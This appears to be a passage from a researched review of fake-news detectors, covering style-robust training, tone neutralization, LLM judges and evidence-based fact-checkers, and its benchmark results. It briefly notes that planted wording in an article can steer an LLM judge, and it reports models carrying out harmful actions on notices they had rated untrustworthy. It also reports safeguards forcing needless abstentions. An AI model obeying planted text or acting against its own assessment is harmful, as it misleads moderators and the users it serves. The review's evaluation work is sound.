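KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two verdicts match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a false article gets p = 0.9, its sober version r = 0.4 and its lurid version u = 0.95. The sober version contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or 0.55, and the lurid one contributes 0.02, so the style loss, which is their average, is about 0.29. That is nearly three times the article's news loss of 0.11, so the next weight update mostly changes the verdict on the sober version. If r rises to 0.85, the style loss falls to 0.016.

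The style loss isn't enough on its own. If the detector gave the correct label a probability of 0.1 for all three versions, its predictions would be consistent but wrong. The news loss, which would then be 2.3, penalizes this.

The remaining loss trains a second output layer to predict why an article is false. For each false training article, GPT-3.5 chooses from four faults: no credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistency with reputable sources. These choices become four yes-or-no labels, which the layer learns to predict for all three versions of the article. True articles get "no" on all four without GPT-3.5 reading them. The labels therefore largely repeat the true-or-false label, with some added detail from a model that had no evidence to consult.

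Wu and colleagues tested SheepDog on all four combinations of newspaper and tabloid styles. Each arrow in this table goes from an ordinary RoBERTa detector's F1 score to SheepDog's.

| Style of true articles / false articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4 → 88.4 | 74.1 → 75.8 | 82.1 → 93.0 |
| National Enquirer / CNN | 76.2 → 81.0 | 71.0 → 74.5 | 52.5 → 85.6 |
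| National Enquirer / New York Times | 75.0 → 79.9 | 70.5 → 74.4 | 53.6 → 86.1 |
| The Sun / CNN | 78.3 → 82.4 | 72.6 → 76.0 | 68.3 → 87.9 |
| The Sun / New York Times | 77.1 → 81.2 | 72.0 → 75.9 | 69.5 → 88.3 |

SheepDog did better than the ordinary detector in every row and no worse on unaltered articles. On rewritten articles, it gained 19 to 33 points on LUN but only four or five on PolitiFact, or about four articles in a test set of 90. Wu and colleagues averaged ten training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test articles. SheepDog still lost seven points on PolitiFact when the articles imitated CNN and the National Enquirer, while the ordinary detector lost 11.

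Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement comes from training on rewritten articles. Without them, it scored 53.3 on LUN's first rewritten test set, barely above plain RoBERTa. Without the reason labels, it scored 84.8, less than a point below the full system. The reasons may still help a moderator, but they are broad. SheepDog flagged all three versions of an article claiming that cannabis oil cures cancer, and each time it gave "false and misleading information" as the main fault. That label doesn't identify the false claim or what contradicts it.

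The variants used in training have to resemble the rewriting the detector will face. Like SheepDog, the older method UDA trains a detector to be consistent across variants of an article, but it makes them by translating articles into another language and back. UDA raised BERT's score on the same LUN test from 56 to 62, while SheepDog raised it to 80. SheepDog scored about 86 on LUN when Wu and colleagues fixed the unreliable tone as "sensational", but about 77 when they fixed it as "emotionally triggering". The test used true news rewritten in the style of a tabloid, which is closer to "sensational".

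GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the test rewrites, which could have made the test too easy. When Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites instead, SheepDog's scores changed by no more than half a point on PolitiFact and GossipCop and fell about four points on LUN. This is reassuring but limited evidence, and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are much less capable than the models whose rewrites Mehdiyev tested in 2026.

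### Changing the emotion

An operator can change an article's emotional tone as well as its publisher style. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had an LLM rewrite the true test articles to sound negative and the false ones to sound positive, with instructions to leave the facts alone. They used the same articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop, and the same training and test split.

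RoBERTa's F1 score fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. SheepDog's score fell less, by 11 points on PolitiFact and six on GossipCop, so training against one kind of rewriting had protected it only partly against another.

The researchers then tried each tone separately on Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the articles without training on labeled examples. Neutral rewriting made false articles hardest to catch, although the researchers had expected the model to associate positive writing with truth and negative writing with falsehood. Llama caught 22 of PolitiFact's 45 false test articles in their original wording and 16 after neutral rewriting. The positive and negative versions were, if anything, slightly easier to catch than the originals.

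### Removing the tone before classification

Their remedy, AdSent, removes tone from the articles. An LLM rewrites every training article in neutral wording, and the researchers train Llama 3.1 8B on the neutral versions and their labels. The system also neutralizes each new article before classifying it. Unlike SheepDog, which trains its network on different tones so that it classifies an article the same way in each, AdSent gives its classifier only the neutral version.

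Neutralizing articles before classifying them works only if the neutralized text is much the same whatever version it starts from. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested this by rewriting articles to be positive, negative or neutral and then neutralizing them again. On these versions, Llama without task-specific training scored within about two points of its score on articles neutralized once.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, neutral | GossipCop, neutral |
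|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 72.7 | 59.3 | 48.7 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 83.0 | 39.6 |
| AdSent | 89.9 | 87.8 | 78.3 |

SheepDog's 39.6 on GossipCop is worse than a coin flip because it flagged 93% of the neutralized true articles as false. On PolitiFact it flagged 31%. Reporters who ask a chatbot for a more neutral draft would risk the same false alarms. Tahmasebi and colleagues say the score fell because robustness to publisher style does not fully carry over to emotional tone. That doesn't explain why a network trained on neutral rewrites of both true and false articles would call nearly all of them false, or why an ordinary DeBERTa classifier, with no protection against rewriting, scored 70 on the same articles. The exact size of the drop may not be reliable, because the published results contain at least one error. DeBERTa's row for PolitiFact gives 100% precision for both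 true and false articles but 70% accuracy, and perfect precision on both would mean no mistakes.

AdSent also did better than SheepDog on manipulations it had not trained for. On the four PolitiFact test sets with imitated publishers, AdSent scored between 84.4 and 87.7, while SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues had designed for those sets, scored between 79.9 and 82.4. The lead is about four or five articles out of 90. Two teams' versions of the same detector can differ by more than this lead, since ordinary RoBERTa scored 87.4 on the unaltered PolitiFact test in one paper and 81.3 in the other.

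The comparison also doesn't show what produced the gain. AdSent's classifier is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't include the natural control, which is the same Llama model trained on articles in their original wording. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, years after the PolitiFact stories, so its training data may include some of the stories or their fact-checks. Size and training labels don't guarantee success, though. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on original and rewritten articles, it scored between 42 and 56 on the three collections.

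Rewriting articles with an LLM before classifying them requires an extra LLM call for each article and can introduce errors, because the classifier judges the rewrite instead of what the author published. An expert in misinformation compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. None of the neutral rewrites had changed a fact, but three of the negative ones, the worst group, had, mostly through altered quotations. The neutral result is encouraging, but a sample of ten can't exclude a true error rate as high as 26%.

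### Repairs that last one round

In these two papers, a disguise based on publishers' styles defeated ordinary detectors, and SheepDog recovered part of the loss. A change of emotional tone then reduced SheepDog's scores, and AdSent recovered most of that loss. Each repair looked strongest against the manipulation it was designed for. Wei and colleagues list as an open challenge moving from accuracy on fixed test sets to measuring risk across the whole system, taking budgets into account. For a detector, that would mean measuring how much effort the next successful disguise takes. AdSent probably increases that effort, since a change of tone alone no longer achieves much. Its designers did not test it against an operator who knows that it neutralizes the tone of every article and changes the content instead.

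Another approach is to update the detector each time new kinds of rewrites appear. However, continuing to train it only on the latest fakes can cause catastrophic forgetting. Training on new articles changes the same weights that stored patterns from the old ones, so the detector can get better at detecting ChatGPT's fakes while getting worse at detecting those written by people.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Catching Chameleons*, proposed a method called DELD to limit this. (Bohan Jiang also led the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT's polished, mixed and invented fakes.) They leave the pretrained network, BERT or T5, unchanged. For each source of disinformation they train a "soft prompt", a short block of adjustable numbers that the network reads as if it were extra words in front of the article. The best length was 12 such words. When fakes from a new model appear, the researchers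 freeze the existing soft prompts, train a new one and put it in front of the others:

input = [prompt k; … ; prompt 2; prompt 1; article]

A small layer on top then classifies the article. The detector applies all the prompts to each article, so when in use it doesn't have to identify which model wrote the article.

They trained the detectors on four collections in turn: 5,000 human-written articles, then about 800 to 1,100 articles each from the open models Vicuna and LLaMA and from ChatGPT. Each collection contained both true and false news. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the earlier collections, from the detector's best accuracy before the final round of training to its accuracy after that round. If accuracy on Vicuna's articles had peaked at 82% and ended at 70%, for example, the drop for Vicuna would be 12 points. A negative value means later training helped.

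After all four rounds, ordinary BERT averaged 73.4% accuracy across the collections, and BERT with DELD averaged 85.2%. T5 averaged 77.0% without DELD and 90.4% with it. The order of training made little difference, as BERT with DELD stayed between 83% and 87% in all four orders the team tried.

Preventing forgetting can explain only part of that gain. When the researchers trained a separate detector for each collection, leaving nothing to forget, DELD still beat ordinary BERT by 12.5 points, slightly more than when the detectors were trained on the collections in sequence. One possible reason is a weak baseline. The paper gives a single learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and it is 50 times the one that Wu and colleagues used for RoBERTa. A rate that high suits soft prompts but can easily damage a full network, so it may have weakened the ordinary detectors if they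 used it too.

DELD still seems to forget some of what it learned, although Jiang, Zhao and colleagues say that freezing the prompts eliminates forgetting. With BERT, it reached 93.6% on human-written articles after training on those alone, but 82.7% after the full sequence. The frozen prompts had not changed, but the network's input now had three more prompts in front of them, and the classification layer had changed.

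The accuracy figures may count only the false articles, in which case they don't measure false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo, which the team tested as a zero-shot judge, scored 10.3% on the human-written collection, where half the articles are true and any fixed answer would score 50%.

DELD also needs labeled fakes from each new model before it can adapt, and the researchers did not test it on a model missing from the training sequence. Each source adds 12 words of prompt, so 20 sources would take up 240 of the 512 positions BERT can read, leaving room for roughly half as much of the article.

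### Lies that survive neutral wording

Trained detectors can also do worse on articles from a new collection, even when the articles haven't been rewritten. Tahmasebi and colleagues trained detectors on PolitiFact and tested them on LUN, which is also mostly political. SheepDog scored 66.3 on LUN's unaltered articles, compared with 93.0 when it had trained on LUN itself. This 27-point drop was larger than any that disguises had caused for SheepDog on LUN. AdSent did better than SheepDog. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) similarly found that a trained detector of machine-generated text could cope with unfamiliar attacks and still fail on new human-written text.

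Results on GossipCop give a rough idea of how well detectors can do from the text alone. Wu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on its unaltered articles, and SheepDog did best with 75.8, less than half a point ahead of the next. Style training could add little there. A reader can seldom tell from an article about two celebrities whether they have separated, and the fact-checkers' labels may also contain errors.

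AdSent's results on the neutralized GossipCop articles imply that it caught about 72% of the false ones and wrongly flagged about 11% of the true ones. At those rates, if only 1% of articles were false, about 6% of the articles it flagged would actually be false.

Neutral rewriting removes a misleading cue, but it doesn't give a detector the facts it needs to recognize a false claim. If a false article said that the invented town's water charges were rising by 18% instead of 8%, the neutral versions of the true and false articles would differ by only one digit, and training on more rewritten examples would not help the detector tell them apart.

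A rewritten article may still contradict itself, cite no sources, or repeat a hoax that appeared many times in the training data, and a detector that ignores tone can concentrate on those clues. False cancer cures are an easy case because the claim is so familiar. A pretrained network also has some general knowledge, which is one reason to build a detector on an LLM instead of RoBERTa, but that knowledge ends where its training data does. Robust training therefore works best against old or implausible falsehoods in new wording. An operator can evade such a detector with a modest claim about a recent local event, such as a false report that the water works failed a lead test last Tuesday, which the detector would need the test results to catch.

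## Can a language model judge a story without looking anything up?

Developers train LLMs on far more text than any collection of labelled news contains. If a report misstates a town's water charges, a model might have learned the right figure in training, or it might at least rate the wrong one as implausible. Researchers test this by giving an LLM only the article and asking for a zero-shot judgement.

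### What the judge has to go on

A language model that looks nothing up can still use facts stored in training, general knowledge of what usually happens, contradictions within the article, and the article's wording. Hu, Sheng and colleagues, in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (2024), examined which of these GPT-3.5 used. They sorted by hand the model's explanations for 500 items from Weibo21, a Chinese collection, and 500 celebrity stories from GossipCop. Many explanations contained more than one kind of reason.

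About two thirds of the explanations mentioned wording, and a similar share appealed to common sense. Only 17% of the Chinese explanations and 24% of the English ones relied on recalled facts, and their verdicts were less accurate than average. In one case GPT-3.5 wrongly claimed that Chinese law already permitted marriage at 18, and so accepted a false report that China had just allowed it.

A model's recall also doesn't stop cleanly at the single date its developer announces. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found several partial cutoffs within a single model, some of them months or even years from the declared date. Smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff and tended to make up an answer instead.

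### From a plain question to a checklist

Jiang and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only for a yes or no on whether an article contained misleading information. Both models did better when they had to write an analysis before the verdict. An LLM generates each piece of text based on what came before, so an analysis can inform the verdict only if it comes first. Even with the analysis, the models generally missed more fakes than the trained RoBERTa classifier did.

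The researchers then gave the models a checklist. The model had to list the people, places, times and main events in the article, then assess whether the events were factual and whether all the elements fitted together, before giving a verdict as either a yes or no or a score from 1 to 100. The table shows miss rates on the three sets of ChatGPT fakes described earlier. For RoBERTa on the invented set, it gives the rate per article.

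| Detector | Polished | Mixed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 1.2% | 15.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4, checklist, yes or no | 13.2% | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4, checklist, score from 1 to 100 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4, checklist without times | 16.1% | 22.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, checklist without events | 52.6% | 59.1% | 71.2% |

Dropping the events hurt performance most because it left the model with no facts to assess. Dropping the times mattered most on the invented set, where articles put old dates beside the 2028 election. A model that ignores the times is probably less likely to detect the mismatch. An LLM has no access to today's date unless someone supplies it, and even with the full checklist and a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4 accepted more than a quarter of the reports about an election that was still five years away.

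GPT-4 did much better than RoBERTa on the invented set and worse on the polished one. But these sets contain only false articles, so a program that always answered "misleading" would beat both models. Results from the scoring version also depend on the score at which an article counts as misleading, and the paper doesn't give that cutoff. A cutoff that flags more articles reduces misses but also flags more true articles. The drop from 13.2% to 4.7% on the polished set could therefore mean that GPT-4 had become better at telling false articles from true ones, or only that it was flagging more articles of both kinds.

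### GPT-4 on ChatGPT's rewrites

Chen and Shu tested LLM judges on the false stories whose ChatGPT versions had fooled their ten readers. The table gives the share of false stories that GPT-4 caught when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step.

| Collection | Prompt | Human-written | Paraphrase | Rewrite | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | Direct | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
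| PolitiFact | Step by step | 62.6% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 41.6% |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | Direct | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| CoAID | Step by step | 81.0% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | Direct | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| GossipCop | Step by step | 26.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% |

On politics and health, GPT-4 had much the same trouble as the human readers. Paraphrasing a false story lowered detection only a little, while expanding its opening sentences lowered it the most. When asked directly, GPT-4 caught 22.0% of the political expansions, and the readers caught 21.4%. GPT-4 caught 10% of the routine-looking news reports with invented details, compared with 9.6% for the readers and none for GPT-3.5.

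On GossipCop, GPT-4 caught about 12 of 231 machine-rewritten stories (5.3%) when asked directly, compared with about nine of the originals (3.8%). This difference is too small to show that rewriting makes false stories easier to catch. GPT-4 accepted almost all the stories in either version, so rewriting could hardly reduce the number it caught. An ordinary report of a celebrity break-up contains nothing implausible to detect.

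When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it caught a larger share of the false stories in every comparison, but this wasn't true of every model. Llama 2 13B caught 40.0% of the human-written political falsehoods without step-by-step reasoning and 14.4% with it. Chen and Shu's test included no true stories, so the results can't show whether reasoning made the models better at telling true stories from false ones or just more or less suspicious.

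Hu and colleagues included true articles, which makes their results more informative. They report averaged F1 scores, as did the earlier tests of trained detectors. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score on GossipCop from 56.8 to 66.6 but left its score on the Chinese posts almost unchanged (67.6 and 67.7).

### A poor judge but a useful adviser

Hu and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with BERT, a far smaller model that they trained on 5,204 labelled Chinese items and 3,884 English ones. BERT scored 75.3 in Chinese and 76.5 in English. GPT-3.5 did best when shown four labelled examples, scoring 72.5 in Chinese and 70.2 in English.

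They blame the model's poor judgement of its own reasons, since it could produce both a sound reason and an unsound one for the same article but was poor at deciding between them. GPT-3.5's English score was 69.8 when it was told to consider only common sense, 61.1 when told to consider only wording, and 66.6 when given no such restriction. *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness, a single model's tendency to settle on a verdict early and then favour whatever supports it.

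So Hu and colleagues let the small model decide. Their system, ARG, gives a BERT-based network the article and two short analyses by GPT-3.5, one of the article's wording and one of its plausibility. The network learns to estimate how useful each analysis is for that article and weights it accordingly. ARG scored 78.4 in Chinese and 79.0 in English, about three points above BERT alone. An existing method does the reverse, showing the LLM the small model's verdict and confidence and letting the LLM decide. It scored 75.7 in Chinese and 73.6 in English, and the English score was lower than that of BERT alone.

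A second version of the system learned to imitate the effect of the analyses, so it did not need GPT-3.5 after training. It kept roughly half the gain. When the full system handled only the 23% of articles about which the second version was least confident, the two together matched the full system's score on the Chinese data.

Hu and colleagues offer weak evidence that there is a lot more to gain. An ideal referee that always picked whichever of three detectors was right (BERT, GPT-3.5 on wording and GPT-3.5 on common sense) would score 90.8 in Chinese and 87.8 in English. But at least one of three coin flips gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 87.5% of the time, so the same referee would score nearly as well by choosing among coin flips.

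### Newer models against trained classifiers

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. The most direct recent comparison is *MANTIS* (2026), which tested seven open-weight LLMs, the newest being DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026), against classifiers trained on the same collections. The tests used the original articles and rewrites by GPT-5-mini, which gave false stories the style of a mainstream newsroom and true ones the style of a tabloid. Each arrow in the table goes from the score on the originals to the score on the rewrites.

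| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 86.6 → 81.4 | 74.8 → 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 89.8 → 81.5 | 74.3 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 70.9 → 52.2 | 52.6 → 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | 72.7 → 54.2 | 48.9 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, zero-shot | 79.5 → 59.1 | 54.9 → 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, zero-shot | 80.4 → 60.9 | 53.5 → 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on original articles | 93.0 → 88.7 | 77.7 → 75.3 |

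The trained classifiers do better than the zero-shot judges in every comparison, and rewriting hurts the zero-shot judges more, at least on political news. The two rows for Llama 3.1 8B show the effect of training most clearly because the underlying model is the same. Training on 360 labelled political articles added 22 points, far more than moving to a version of Llama with nearly nine times as many parameters. When Tahmasebi and colleagues tested AdSent, they did not include a control of Llama trained on ordinary articles, without any neutralizing. In the *MANTIS* tests, that control did about as well as AdSent, so much of AdSent's lead over SheepDog probably came from its larger pretrained model.

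The test was unfavorable to the LLMs, though. The prompt allowed only a one-word answer, "fake" or "real", which ruled out the reasoning that helped newer models in *Many Ways to Be Fake*. Also, none of the seven LLMs is among the strongest available.

The trained classifiers also had the advantage of being tested on the same collection they had learned from. After training on English celebrity news, the *MANTIS* detector, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist rewriting, was only 61% accurate on Chinese posts from Weibo21, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 67.6 on a different selection from Weibo21 without training for the task. The selections are not strictly comparable, but a model without such training may well be the better choice for a language or subject that has no labelled articles.

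### Misses and false alarms

A single score hides which kind of error a judge makes. It is possible to recover this from the *MANTIS* results, because the test sets are half true and half false. If A is accuracy and M is the averaged F1 score, both as fractions, then

gap = 2 √((A − M) / (1 − M))

where the gap is the difference between the share of true articles and the share of false articles that the detector classifies correctly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had A = 0.811 and M = 0.804 on PolitiFact, which gives a gap of 0.38. Its accuracy is the average of the two shares, so they must be 100% and 62%.

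For Llama's scores in *MANTIS*, the formula gives 42 correct answers in one class and 23 in the other, but it doesn't show which class is which. The 23 are almost certainly the false articles, because Tahmasebi and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 3.1 8B caught 22 of PolitiFact's 45 false test articles.

On that reading, DeepSeek accepted all 45 true political articles and caught 28 of the 45 false ones. After the rewriting, it still accepted every true article, even in tabloid style, but caught 14 of the false ones. On GossipCop's original articles, it wrongly flagged 13 of 792 true stories (1.6%) and caught 175 of 792 false ones (22%). *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora’s Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* reports a similar pattern. LLMs recognized real news far better than people, but were no better than people at spotting fakes, with an accuracy of about 60%.

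If 1% of celebrity stories were false, about 12% of DeepSeek's flags would be correct, compared with about 6% of AdSent's, based on the rates implied by the AdSent results on neutralized GossipCop articles. AdSent would catch over three times as many falsehoods but produce nearly seven times as many false alarms. Trained classifiers return a probability, so a platform could raise the threshold to get fewer, more reliable flags from them too. A fair test would compare how many false stories the two detectors catch at the same false alarm rate, but none of these studies does this.

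### Two judges with the same score

Strong benchmark results can hide a lot of disagreement. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 LLMs on finding cancer misinformation on Reddit and selected two of the best, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash. GPT-4o was given one labelled example and Gemini five, so neither was strictly zero-shot. On human-labelled posts, the models had F1 scores of 0.891 and 0.893, and each caught 98% of the misinformation.

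The team then ran both models on the full corpus of roughly 134,000 posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680. They agreed on only 1,730, which is 35% of the posts that at least one model flagged.

These numbers limit how many of the flags could be correct. If each model caught 98% of the misinformation in the corpus, then at least 96% of it must be among the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, so the corpus contained at most about 1,800 misinformation posts. At most 1,766 of GPT-4o's 2,933 flags, or 60%, could then be correct, and at most 48% of Gemini's. On the labelled posts, the same F1 scores and catch rates imply a precision of about 82% for both models. If the models caught less than 98%, the limits would be higher, but the models would also have missed a larger share of misinformation than they did on the benchmark.

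The researchers kept only the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, and described these as a conservative set, not an estimate of how common cancer misinformation is. Requiring two models to agree is an easy way to remove false alarms, but it can't remove mistakes that both models make.

### True news that looks false

GPT-3.5 rejected a report about a Chinese official who supposedly had nine properties, six wives and the welfare payments of 509 people, because such a case would be incredibly rare. The report was false, but the same reasoning would lead a model to reject a true report of an equally rare event, and rare events make up a good deal of the news.

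The risk is greatest for events after a model's training ends. If a prime minister resigns the following month, a true report of the resignation contradicts everything the model has stored. Wei and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of LLM judges, which can become unstable when a text conflicts with what they learned in training. DeepSeek's clean record on true PolitiFact articles is little reassurance, because those articles are years old and its training data may well include whatever was surprising about them.

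False alarms also depend on the question and the amount of text. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) gave a Llama model 7,000 bare headlines and asked whether each contained misinformation. The model flagged 53% of the false headlines and 31% of the true ones. A headline has little text to check for consistency, and asking about misinformation may itself make the model more likely to report it.

Wei and colleagues describe further errors that come from how the test is set up. A judge may favor coherent-sounding reasoning over valid reasoning, and a small change in the instructions can change the verdict. Because the judge reads its instructions and the article as one stretch of text, someone can also plant wording in the article that steers the verdict. This last problem is new, since trained classifiers do not follow instructions.

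Mistaken verdicts can mislead readers as well as moderators. Wei and colleagues cite a study by DeVerna and others in which, in some conditions, fact-checks written by an LLM made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Language and politics

Most of this evidence is in English, and results in other languages are uneven. *CANDY* (2025) tested LLMs on about 20,000 items of Chinese misinformation and found that they had trouble judging them accurately, even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. *ProBel* (2026) covers a related task, recognizing propaganda, which depends on persuasive techniques and not on whether the claims are true. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 66. In Arabic, GPT-5 scored 65 but Gemini scored 51, close to the 50 expected from random guessing. A much smaller model trained for the task beat both, scoring 76 in Arabic and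 74 in English.

Arabic and Chinese have hundreds of millions of speakers. In languages with little text online, a model has fewer stored facts to compare a story with, so it would probably judge less accurately. According to the long-tail argument, fluent fakes could also do the most harm where these less-documented languages are spoken.

Political lean is harder to measure. Early audits of ChatGPT found that it repeated Chinese government positions more often in Chinese than in English. A model that does this could also judge the same claim differently depending on the language of the article. But those audits examined what ChatGPT wrote, not how it judged other people's texts. To measure lean in its verdicts, researchers would need to compare its false alarms and misses on true and false stories that favour each side and are matched for difficulty.

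### Old stories and remembered answers

Benchmark contamination is also a problem with collections as old as PolitiFact's. It may have inflated the LLMs' scores, but it can't have helped BERT in the same way, because BERT's pretraining data was much smaller and came mostly from books and Wikipedia.

In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models rated the credibility of 490 false claims from fact-checking sites and 466 news items from the Associated Press and NPR on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the real news higher on every topic. But when the false claims were newly generated, the gap between true and false was much smaller, at 0.38 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Gemma 2 27B. The gap may have been wider for the fact-checked claims because the models remembered them, or because the generated ones were better written. The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models had recognized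 the false claims by the fact-checkers' phrasing.

Benchmarks such as *LiveFact* (2026) use recent events, which makes it less likely that a model already knows the answers but doesn't rule it out. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers had addressed only after six models' training cutoffs, and found some for which every model could produce an article suspiciously close to the real fact-check. Some of these concerned old events or long-standing policies. Others were new in form, but a model could settle them by combining facts it already had.

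A model's familiarity with old claims distorts tests of how well it handles new events. This familiarity helps moderators, though, because a lot of disinformation recycles old material that an LLM can reject without looking anything up. On recent or very local claims, the model can judge only by plausibility and wording, and an LLM can make a false story plausible and well written.

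## Does giving the model evidence solve the problem?

Retrieval can remove the main weakness of evidence-free judging, but only if the evidence is online, the system finds it and the model reads it correctly. In the earlier example of a false report that the invented town's water works failed a lead test last Tuesday, a judge that can search might find the laboratory's results.

### One claim, step by step

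An evidence-based checker first picks out the claims worth checking. The report might say, in three sentences, that water charges went up by 8% in April, that the waterworks failed a lead test on Tuesday, and that local families deserve better. The first sentence is true and the last is an opinion. If the checker verified only the first, perhaps because figures look easy to check, it would pass the report without examining the claim about the lead test.

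The checker then rewrites each remaining sentence as a claim that makes sense on its own, with the town's name and the full date. Without the date, a search may return a failed test from the 1990s, which the model may count as support.

Next, the system sends queries to a search engine or a stored collection of documents. Some search methods match words and others match meaning. Many systems combine the two and keep the few passages that seem most relevant. The choice of query matters a great deal. In a test on 20 real claims reported in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six. Model-written questions found it for nine and human-written questions for 16. A longer list of queries, some of which drew on the human annotators' answers, found it for 19.

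The system may then have a page from the water company, a story in the local paper and an article on a site the operator set up last month. Most systems do not rank these by reliability, and asking the model to rate them may not be enough. In an experiment in *Beyond Belief*, five models rated the trustworthiness of false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, and then a user asked them to act on the notices. The models carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. These were simulated office tasks, not fact-checks, but the result suggests that a checker should drop doubtful sources before the verdict rather than rely on the model to discount them.

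Finally, the model gives a verdict with reasons, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". It can get this wrong even when it has the right passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a test claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". An automatic safeguard detected that no passage backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

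### Finding the evidence and using it

Pavlíček and colleagues studied how often a checker fails because it lacks the evidence and how often it fails despite having it. They took 293 claims from three benchmarks. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims that people wrote for the benchmarks and that can be checked against Wikipedia, while AVeriTeC contains real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, checked each claim twice. It first searched a tiny collection of only the passages that the benchmarks' annotators had marked as evidence. It then searched the full sources, either 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims or a large archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

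One search of the tiny collections returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. Accuracy was still only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. Two thirds of the AVeriTeC claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%.

Many of the errors were unnecessary abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the benchmarks label as supported or refuted, and the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of these 33, and the safeguards overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. The safeguards require, for example, that a "supported" verdict rest on at least one passage that the model marked as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. They are meant to prevent verdicts without evidence, but they lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points. Abstentions and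 overturned verdicts also occurred in a separate test, in which ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters judged identical passages.

With the full sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in those whose correct answer was "not enough information". The tiny collections contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, which made abstaining easy. The whole of Wikipedia contains something related to almost any subject, and the model probably mistook related passages for evidence.

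Many developers respond to such failures by letting the model search again. Pavlíček and colleagues tested systems that decide whether the first results suffice, plan a list of questions, or work as an agent that chooses its own searches. These systems made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain on either kind of collection. However, the samples were too small to detect gains of a few points, and repeating 293 identical requests changed 20 verdicts. A stronger model might make better use of extra searches, but more searching could not fix this model's errors in reading.

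### Claims that fact-checkers have examined

AVeriTeC is the main test of evidence-based checking on real claims. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. Annotators turned the evidence for each claim into questions and answers, then chose one of four verdicts. They chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" for a politician's 2020 claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

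In 2025 Akhtar and colleagues ran a competition on 1,000 new claims, all from 2024. Each system had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics card, and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The organizers supplied about 1,000 web addresses for each claim and left out pages that had appeared after the claim. Without that limit, a system would often find the published fact-check and copy its verdict.

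A correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found adequate evidence. An LLM split the annotators' evidence into single facts and counted how many of them the system's evidence supported:

recall = reference facts supported by the retrieved evidence / all reference facts

The verdict counted only if recall was above 0.5. If the annotators' evidence contained six facts, a system had to cover at least four of them.

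The winner, a team from the Czech Technical University, scored 33.2%, and the organizers' baseline scored 20.2%. The table gives the share of claims in each group for which a system earned credit.

| Claims | Winner | Average of seven teams |
|---|---|---|
| About numbers | 17% | 16% |
| About quotations | 49% | 25% |
| About events | 40% | 30% |
| About causes | 41% | 30% |
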